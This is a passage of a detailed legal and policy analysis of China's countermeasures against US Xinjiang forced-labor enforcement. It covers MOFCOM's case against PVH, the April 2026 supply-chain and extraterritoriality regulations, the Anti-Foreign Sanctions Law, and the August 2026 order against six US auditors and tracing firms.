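MOFCOM argues that PVH boycotted Xinjiang cotton "without any factual basis", in Xinhua's words, which the Global Times repeated. A company may normally drop a supplier over price or quality, but in MOFCOM's view, dropping one because of a false accusation against its whole region is discrimination. The ministry applies the same reasoning to the American law behind such decisions. In August 2026, it said the US measures lacked a factual basis and called them "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *China opposes U.S. suppression of Chinese firms over so-called "forced labor prevention"* (2026).

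"Without any factual basis" goes too far. The UN human rights office concluded in its 2022 assessment that government labor schemes in Xinjiang may involve coercion, which gives a buyer a reason for caution unrelated to prejudice against Chinese firms. The assessment doesn't prove anything about a particular farm or mill, and a supplier that treats its workers well has a real grievance when it loses orders because it is in Xinjiang.

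The companies' case doesn't depend on who is right about forced labor, because an American importer has to act on the UFLPA's presumption whatever it believes. WilmerHale treats PVH as a company that stopped buying to comply with its home country's law, and notes that China had generally been cautious about punishing such companies. PVH says in its annual report that it seeks to comply with all applicable laws.

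This is a good defense for clothes bound for the United States, but a weaker one for the rest. The UFLPA doesn't stop PVH from selling a Xinjiang cotton shirt in Shanghai, so a company that avoids the cotton everywhere is doing more than the law requires. It may have sensible reasons, such as the cost of keeping two kinds of cotton apart or the opinions of its European customers, but it can't attribute the whole decision to American law. MOFCOM could have strengthened its case by showing that PVH had refused Xinjiang cotton for clothes sold outside the United States.

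In January 2025, MOFCOM's spokesperson also said, "Honest and law-abiding foreign entities have nothing to worry about." This assurance doesn't help a company that can obey one country's law only by breaking another's.

### The two regulations of 2026

In April 2026 China's State Council, the central government's cabinet, issued two regulations that make such conflicts more likely. They outrank MOFCOM's rules for the UEL. Neither mentions Xinjiang, but both could apply to a company that avoids cotton from the region.

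The supply chain regulation came out on April 7. Article 15, as translated in Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, covers foreign companies that interrupt normal transactions with Chinese parties or discriminate against them, and so harm or threaten the security of China's supply chains. The government can ban such a company from trading with China, investing there or dealing with anyone in the country, and it can extend these measures to businesses the company controls. People and firms in China must carry out the measures, and the authorities can stop those who don't from leaving the country.

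The UEL rules require serious damage to a Chinese party, but under Article 15 a threat of harm can be enough. Debevoise reads the article even more broadly, treating discrimination against a Chinese supplier and harm to the supply chain as separate grounds. The firm has no doubt that the article covers a foreign company that refuses to use wool from Xinjiang.

Article 13 concerns people who collect information about supply chains in China. Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, describes it as an explicit ban on unauthorized audits. But the firm's own translation is narrower, and directs the authorities to act against people who break existing Chinese laws and rules while collecting such information. Debevoise also thinks the article restates older prohibitions, though it thinks those prohibitions probably cover unapproved audits for the UFLPA. Companies had reason to worry before 2026. In 2023 the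 authorities raided the Mintz Group, an American investigations firm, and fined it about $1.5 million, reportedly over work on Xinjiang.

The regulation on foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction followed on April 13. It covers foreign laws that China considers unlawful because they regulate conduct outside the country that made them. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*, the Ministry of Justice examines, among other things, whether the country behind a foreign measure has a proper connection to the conduct and whether the measure harms China. If the ministry finds against the measure, nobody may carry it out or help to do so, though Chinese citizens and organizations can apply for an exemption.

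Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) describes a new "malicious entity list", separate from the UEL, that can include foreigners who promote or take part in such a measure. Possible penalties include frozen assets and deportation. Chinese firms that suffer losses can also sue whoever carried out the measure.

The ministry made its first finding within five weeks, on May 15, according to the law firm Linklaters. It concerned a European Commission investigation into subsidies. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* reports that a further finding on August 19 did too. A similar finding against the UFLPA would be a much bigger step because it would make complying with the American law an offense in China.

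### One supplier, two sets of rules

Suppose an American clothing company buys yarn from a mill in Xinjiang and sells the finished shirts in both the United States and China.

If the company keeps the mill, US customs will block the shirts unless the company proves that they involve no forced labor. Moving the order to another part of China won't help if the new supplier is on the UFLPA list. On July 31, 2026, Washington added 43 Chinese companies to that list, including cotton textile makers, as Zhang (2026) reports in *China Slams US Move to Expand Xinjiang Forced-Labor Entity List*. This brought the total to 187, according to the law firm Thompson Hine.

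To prove that the mill is clean, the company would have to trace the cotton and find out how the workers came to be there, and its investigators could get into the same trouble as the Mintz Group. It also has fewer specialists to choose from. On August 5, 2026, MOFCOM banned anyone in China from dealing with six American bodies, including supply-chain auditors and tracing companies, according to Xinhua's *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons says the ban doesn't outlaw audits themselves. But every obstacle to checking a mill gives a company more reason to drop it unchecked, which is what Beijing objects to.

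If the company drops the mill, it satisfies Washington but risks action under Chinese rules. The mill can complain to MOFCOM, which can investigate and list the company as it did PVH. Officials can also use Article 15 of the supply-chain regulation. If the Ministry of Justice ever finds against the UFLPA, the mill could sue for its losses. By Debevoise's reading, only the company's Chinese subsidiary, not its American parent, could then ask for an exemption. Zhong Lun cites a broadly similar lawsuit in Nanjing, in which a Chinese company recovered more than 80 million yuan from a foreign business partner that had stopped paying because of another country's sanctions.

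The company could also split its production, using Xinjiang yarn in shirts for China and other yarn in shirts for America. This is probably the closest it can get to obeying both governments, but it would have to keep the two supply chains strictly apart, and the mill would still lose its American orders.

Most companies in this position will probably fear Washington more than Beijing. US customs can stop any shipment, while PVH went more than a year on the UEL without a penalty, and Debevoise observes that China has used its tools relatively rarely. The firm mostly advises companies to be discreet by taking care over who carries out audits and how, revising contract clauses that refer to foreign sanctions, and avoiding language that could sound like discrimination against China when they announce a change of suppliers. A company that follows this advice can still drop the mill, provided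 it doesn't give the reason.

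## The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and the countermeasures over Xinjiang

PVH had a business in China to lose, but many of the people and organizations that Beijing has punished over Xinjiang had little or no business there. They include legislators, scholars, human rights groups and firms that help American customs trace goods. China began sanctioning such critics in 2020, before it had a law for the purpose.

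### The counter-sanctions of 2020 and 2021

On July 13, 2020, four days after the US Treasury sanctioned the XPSB, China's foreign ministry announced sanctions on Senators Marco Rubio and Ted Cruz and Representative Chris Smith, all Republicans. It also sanctioned Sam Brownback, the US ambassador for religious freedom, and the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, which monitors human rights in China. The ministry did not say what the sanctions consisted of.

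China's response to the joint Western sanctions of March 22, 2021 was larger and more specific. The EU had listed four officials and the XPCC's police. The same day, China listed four European bodies and ten Europeans: five members of the European Parliament, three national legislators and two scholars, including Adrian Zenz, a German researcher known for his work on the camps. The bodies included the European Parliament's human rights subcommittee and MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China. China barred the ten and their families from the mainland, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted the ten and institutions linked to them from doing business with China.

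China then sanctioned nine Britons and four British bodies on March 26, adding a freeze on any property they had in China and a ban on Chinese citizens and institutions dealing with them. One of the bodies was Essex Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, four of whom had written a legal opinion on alleged genocide in Xinjiang. The next day China sanctioned the Canadian legislator Michael Chong, a Canadian parliamentary subcommittee and two members of the US Commission on International Religious Freedom, which advises the American government.

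Western governments had sanctioned officials and police they held responsible for detentions. China responded mostly by sanctioning people for what they had said, written or voted for, and accused them of spreading lies. China has never published the number of detainees, though that would be the obvious way to correct a scholar's estimate if it was wrong.

China's sanctions on Europeans also stalled an investment treaty with the EU. The two sides had agreed in principle on the Comprehensive Agreement on Investment in December 2020, but it needed the European Parliament's consent. On May 20, 2021, the parliament voted 599 to 30, with 58 abstentions, to stop considering the agreement until China lifted the sanctions, which covered some of the parliament's own members. Many members already disliked the agreement because of forced labor, so it might have failed anyway.

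China has since lifted some of these sanctions. On April 30, 2025, the European Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, announced that China was dropping its restrictions on the parliament's members and its human rights subcommittee. In January 2026, on a visit to Beijing, British Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that China had lifted its restrictions on serving British parliamentarians. Neither change covered the scholars, and dropping the European restrictions did not revive the investment agreement. Rubio was still under Chinese sanctions when he became US Secretary of State in January 2025, but China's foreign minister dealt with him anyway.

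### What the law allows

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (AFSL) of June 10, 2021 gave such measures a statutory basis. According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun's *中国反制裁及出口管制相关清单措施概述* (2025), Article 3 applies when a foreign state violates international law and the basic norms of international relations, uses pretexts or its own laws to contain China, and takes discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organizations. Article 3 turns the sovereignty argument of October 2019 into a legal test, and the Chinese government decides whether a foreign measure meets it.

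Article 4 lets government departments list anyone who takes part, directly or indirectly, in drafting, deciding on or carrying out such a measure. Article 5 also covers people and organizations that took no part in it. According to China Justice Observer's *Anti-foreign Sanctions Law of China* (2021), the departments can act against a listed person's spouse and immediate relatives, a listed organization's senior executives, and organizations that a listed party runs or helped to set up.

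Article 6 allows the departments to refuse visas to listed parties or deport them, freeze their property in China, bar people in China from dealing with them, and take "other necessary measures". Article 7 makes the departments' decisions final, so a listed party cannot appeal to a court.

Articles 11 and 12 are mainly a problem for companies. Article 11 requires everyone in China, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, to carry out the countermeasures. Article 12 forbids anyone to carry out or help carry out a foreign discriminatory measure, and lets Chinese citizens and organizations sue violators for losses. Several Chinese courts accepted such suits in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *2026年中国反制裁制度最新进展* (2026).

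Article 15 extends the law to foreigners who carry out, assist or support other acts that endanger China's sovereignty, security or development interests. A department applying this article does not need to show that the target took part in a sanctions decision, and the law does not specify how much support is required.

The State Council added implementing rules on March 23, 2025, that offer a little relief. A listed party can ask the department to lift the measures by showing that it has corrected its conduct, and someone in China with a special need can apply for permission to deal with a listed party. *Auditing the Auditors*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, warns that the exemption procedure and its timing are untested in a case like the August 2026 order.

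The rules also extend the law's ban on dealings to fields such as education, legal services, culture and sport, and let government departments block data transfers to a listed party. Under the rules, people in China who ignore a countermeasure can lose access to government contracts, foreign trade and cross-border data transfers. The authorities can also restrict their right to leave the country or live there.

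### From Hong Kong to Kharon

The first announced use of the AFSL, on July 23, 2021, concerned Hong Kong. China sanctioned six Americans and one organization after the United States had sanctioned Chinese officials in Hong Kong and warned businesses about operating in the city. One of the six was Wilbur Ross, who as commerce secretary had announced the 2019 listing of Xinjiang's police.

China first used the law over Xinjiang on December 21, 2021, eleven days after the US Treasury sanctioned the heads of the regional government. China barred four members of the US Commission on International Religious Freedom from entering the country, froze any property they had there and forbade Chinese citizens and institutions to deal with them. One of the four was Nury Turkel, a Uyghur American lawyer with relatives in Xinjiang, so the entry ban meant more to him than it would to most American officials.

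On December 26, 2023, China sanctioned Kharon, an American company that researches sanctions risks, along with its director of investigations, Edmund Xu, and Nicole Morgret, a former researcher at the Center for Advanced Defense Studies. The foreign ministry accused Kharon of collecting sensitive information on Xinjiang and providing evidence for American sanctions. China froze any property the three had in the country, banned dealings with them and barred Xu and Morgret from entry.

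Kharon continued to work for the American government after the sanctions. In December 2025, Kharon (2025) announced an expanded agreement with US customs, whose officers use its data platform to enforce the UFLPA. An American data company with the American government as a customer can manage without China, though the sanctions may have made it harder for Kharon to find sources or staff there.

Xinjiang accounts for a small part of the law's use. China added two parties to the list in 2022, seven in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 39 in 2025, according to WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026). Much of the 2024 increase came from American defense companies, such as the General Dynamics and Lockheed Martin businesses that make up the spring entries in GvW's *Konsolidierte Anti-Sanctions List*. But in December 2024 China also listed two Canadian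 groups, the Uyghur Rights Advocacy Project and the Canada Tibet Committee, and 20 people connected with them.

### The American listings of July 31, 2026

On July 31, 2026, Washington added 43 Chinese companies to the 144 names already on the UFLPA list, the largest expansion so far. They included producers of aluminum, clothing, copper, cotton and tomatoes. The listings took effect on August 3. By then US customs had refused entry under the UFLPA to more than 24,300 shipments worth nearly $1 billion, according to HSToday's *DHS Adds Companies to the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List*.

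According to Thomson Reuters' *DHS updates UFLPA Entity List* (2026), Washington listed 41 of the companies for obtaining materials connected to Xinjiang or to government labor schemes and four for links to labor transfers, with two in both groups. Most were therefore listed because of what they bought. A manufacturer in eastern China can be listed because of a raw material, even if nobody has found coercion in its own factory.

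MOFCOM objected the next day. It denied that Xinjiang had any forced labor and complained about the timing, because the two countries' chief trade officials had held a video call on July 30, according to Global Times' *China slams US move to add 40 Chinese firms* (2026). MOFCOM retaliated four days later.

### Order No. 2 and its six targets

On August 5, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) barred organizations and individuals in China from transactions, cooperation and other activities with six American entities. The ministry said in the order that they had "assisted and supported" unlawful American sanctions over Xinjiang, but gave no details of what any of them had done. Morrison Foerster's *MOFCOM Places the Responsible Business Alliance on China’s Countermeasure List* (2026) notes that MOFCOM froze no assets and banned nobody from entering China. The law firm also thought MOFCOM had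 not connected the order to the July 31 listings, but a ministry spokesperson did so the same day in the ministry's *商务部新闻发言人就对美国联邦通信委员会、美国土安全部系列涉华消极措施实施反制答记者问* (2026).

Two of the six, Applied DNA Sciences and Stratum Reservoir, had worked together to trace where cotton was grown. Stratum mainly analyzes rocks and fluids for the oil industry, but its Isotech division also tests cotton. The method compares the proportions of stable isotopes, which are forms of an element with different weights. In a plant, these proportions partly reflect the local water and climate. In May 2024 the two companies published tests of 822 cotton products from American retailers and online shops. They found traces of Xinjiang cotton in 19 percent. Among the positive samples sold as having a single origin, more than half had labels that mentioned only American cotton.

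Global Times' *A GT investigation examines the funding, government ties and questionable business practices* (2026) objects that such a test identifies a probable place of origin but doesn't show how workers were paid or recruited. That is correct, but customs uses the test only to establish origin. The presumption of forced labor comes from an American law, the UFLPA, so the objection applies to that law rather than to the test.

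Altana Technologies makes software that applies artificial intelligence to public and private data to work out which companies supply which others. US customs has used it since 2023 to look for suspect shipments. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security committed nearly $7.5 million more to Altana for tools, including one on forced labor. Of the six, Altana probably has the clearest role in enforcing the UFLPA.

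The Responsible Business Alliance (RBA) is an industry coalition with a code of conduct for suppliers and a program for auditing their factories, especially in electronics. Its Responsible Minerals Initiative assesses smelters and refiners. Chinese commentators cited by Morrison Foerster say that the RBA uses its audits to press suppliers to show that they use no materials or labor from Xinjiang, and that its data reaches American customs. Chinese authorities have not endorsed this explanation.

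Human Rights in China, a New York group that overseas Chinese students and scientists founded in 1989, documents abuses and campaigns against them. The Global Times accuses it of supplying false claims about Xinjiang and lobbying for tougher laws.

### The wrong Verite?

The sixth name is "Verite Group, Inc." The order, as published in 中国网's *关于对应用DNA科学公司等6家美国实体采取反制措施的决定* (2026), gives its address as Suite 200, Business Court, in Sterling, Virginia. A company of that name has its offices there. Craft's *Verite Group* describes it as a software developer and consultancy that supports "government missions", and ZoomInfo's *Verite Group* calls it a network security firm with 11 to 50 employees. Neither profile mentions cotton, labor or Xinjiang.

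Verité, a labor rights nonprofit in Amherst, Massachusetts, fits the accusation much better. Chinese security forces raided its Shenzhen affiliate in April 2021 and the authorities then closed it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China closes U.S. labour auditor as tensions mount over forced labour allegations* (2021). The Global Times, in *China* (2021), accused the affiliate of fabricating a report on forced labor in the cotton industry. Its editorial on the August order, *No need to show courtesy to the enforcers and accomplices* (2026), blamed "Verite Group, Inc." for a fabricated report on the same subject. *中國關閉一家美國在華勞動審計機構 加大力度反擊強迫勞動指控* (Wei, Xiao and Moss, 2021) shows that the Shenzhen affiliate used the same Chinese name, 维泰, that MOFCOM uses for the listed company.

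MOFCOM therefore probably meant to list the labor nonprofit and listed a software company by mistake. It may also have had an undisclosed complaint against the software company, whose government work could be relevant. The ban formally applies to the company in Virginia, but a cautious factory manager in China will now avoid the nonprofit too. Steptoe, in its analysis of the order, took the nonprofit to be the listed organization.

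### What the order can stop

Applied DNA had already stopped testing textiles when China listed it. In a May 2026 filing with US regulators, which the Global Times cites, the company appears as BNB Plus Corp and describes its main business as holding a cryptocurrency. It had ended its isotope tests during the previous financial year. MOFCOM could punish the company for past work or warn other laboratories, but there was no textile testing left to stop. Listing the company under its old name also suggests that MOFCOM did not check closely what its targets were doing in 2026.

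The ban would have had limited effect even on a busy laboratory, because testers can buy a shirt in Ohio and analyze it without the consent of anyone in China. But they may need fresh samples of Xinjiang cotton for comparison, and those could become harder to get.

Steptoe draws the same distinction between Altana and the auditors. Altana can build much of its map from shipping records, company registers and other countries' customs data, so the ban on dealings may leave gaps but cannot stop its mapping. An auditor has to get into the factory. Steptoe expects China to restrict exports of the underlying data next, which would affect every foreign mapping company, whether or not China has listed it.

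The order affected the RBA immediately. On August 6, a Chinese trade association for the minerals industry told companies to halt audits, training, fee payments and data submissions involving the RBA and its minerals program, according to MLex's *Chinese mineral companies urged to halt Responsible Business Alliance cooperation* (2026). The association warned that the companies could lose orders from customers. The Responsible Minerals Initiative's *RBA Statement on China Ministry of Commerce Decision* (2026) announced on August 17 that smelters in China would keep their current status until further notice. This protects the smelters' sales for now, but their customers will rely on increasingly old inspections.

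European companies are also affected. In October 2025 the European Commission recognized the minerals program's assessments for tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, so EU importers can rely on them under the EU's conflict minerals law. Many of the smelters the program assesses are Chinese. The order targets American customs enforcement, but it may do more damage to a European scheme that has little to do with Xinjiang.

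The replies match what each organization has at stake in China. In its *RBA Statement on China Ministry of Commerce Decision* (2026), the Responsible Business Alliance (RBA), which has members and suppliers in China, promised "full compliance" and noted that its work outside the country could continue. In *HRIC Sanctioned by Chinese Government*, Human Rights in China called the listing retaliation and "a badge of honor". It was surprised to be listed beside organizations it had never heard of, and joked that many people in China might now be learning of its existence for the first time.

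### How restrained was it?

MOFCOM called its countermeasures of August 5 restrained overall. That day's announcements also included measures unrelated to Xinjiang, aimed at the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment and had restricted imports of Chinese drones and other products. China tightened controls on drone exports to the United States and suspended the use of American bodies for follow-up factory inspections under its product safety scheme. Wu and Leung (2026) report in *‘No choice but to take necessary countermeasures’* that it also opened a national security investigation into imported printing and copying equipment. A separate order banned dealings with Compliance Testing LLC for helping the FCC, according to Xinhua's *China places U.S. firm Compliance Testing LLC on countermeasure list* (2026).

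The Xinjiang order was fairly restrained. MOFCOM used one of the penalties in Article 6 and did not target executives, families, or any large American importer. It also did not forbid companies to obey the UFLPA, although in May 2026 it had ordered everyone in China not to comply with American sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries. The order looks less restrained to a Chinese smelter that needs an RBA assessment to sell abroad.

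The order is also hard to reconcile with Beijing's sovereignty argument. MOFCOM relies on its authority over people in China, much as the United States relies on its authority over its own border to enforce the UFLPA. Beijing would reply that it is responding to an earlier wrong. That reply works only if refusing to import Xinjiang cotton is a wrong, which China's own order makes harder to argue.

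### The listings of October 28

MOFCOM had warned on August 5 that it would retaliate further if Washington introduced new restrictions. On October 28, Washington added BGI Group, its subsidiary BGI Genomics, and MGI Tech, which has the same ultimate owner, to the UFLPA list, bringing the total to 190 companies. The Department of Homeland Security said the three companies helped the Xinjiang government build and run mass surveillance using genetic data, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026). These grounds for a forced labor listing were close to the original case against the XPSB.

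This is an odd use of a forced labor law. The department listed all three companies under the provision on transfers of people out of Xinjiang, but its announcement mostly describes genetic testing. It also listed the two BGI companies for their sources of material. If the companies do help the police track minorities, the Commerce Department's export blacklist seems a better fit.

All three companies rejected the accusations, and MGI said it would seek removal from the list (Ma, 2026, *3 Chinese genomics companies strongly oppose US blacklisting*). MGI added that the United States was a limited part of its business. According to Xinhua, MOFCOM called the listings contrary to "humanitarian principles" and again promised "necessary measures". China appears to have taken no countermeasure against these listings by early December.
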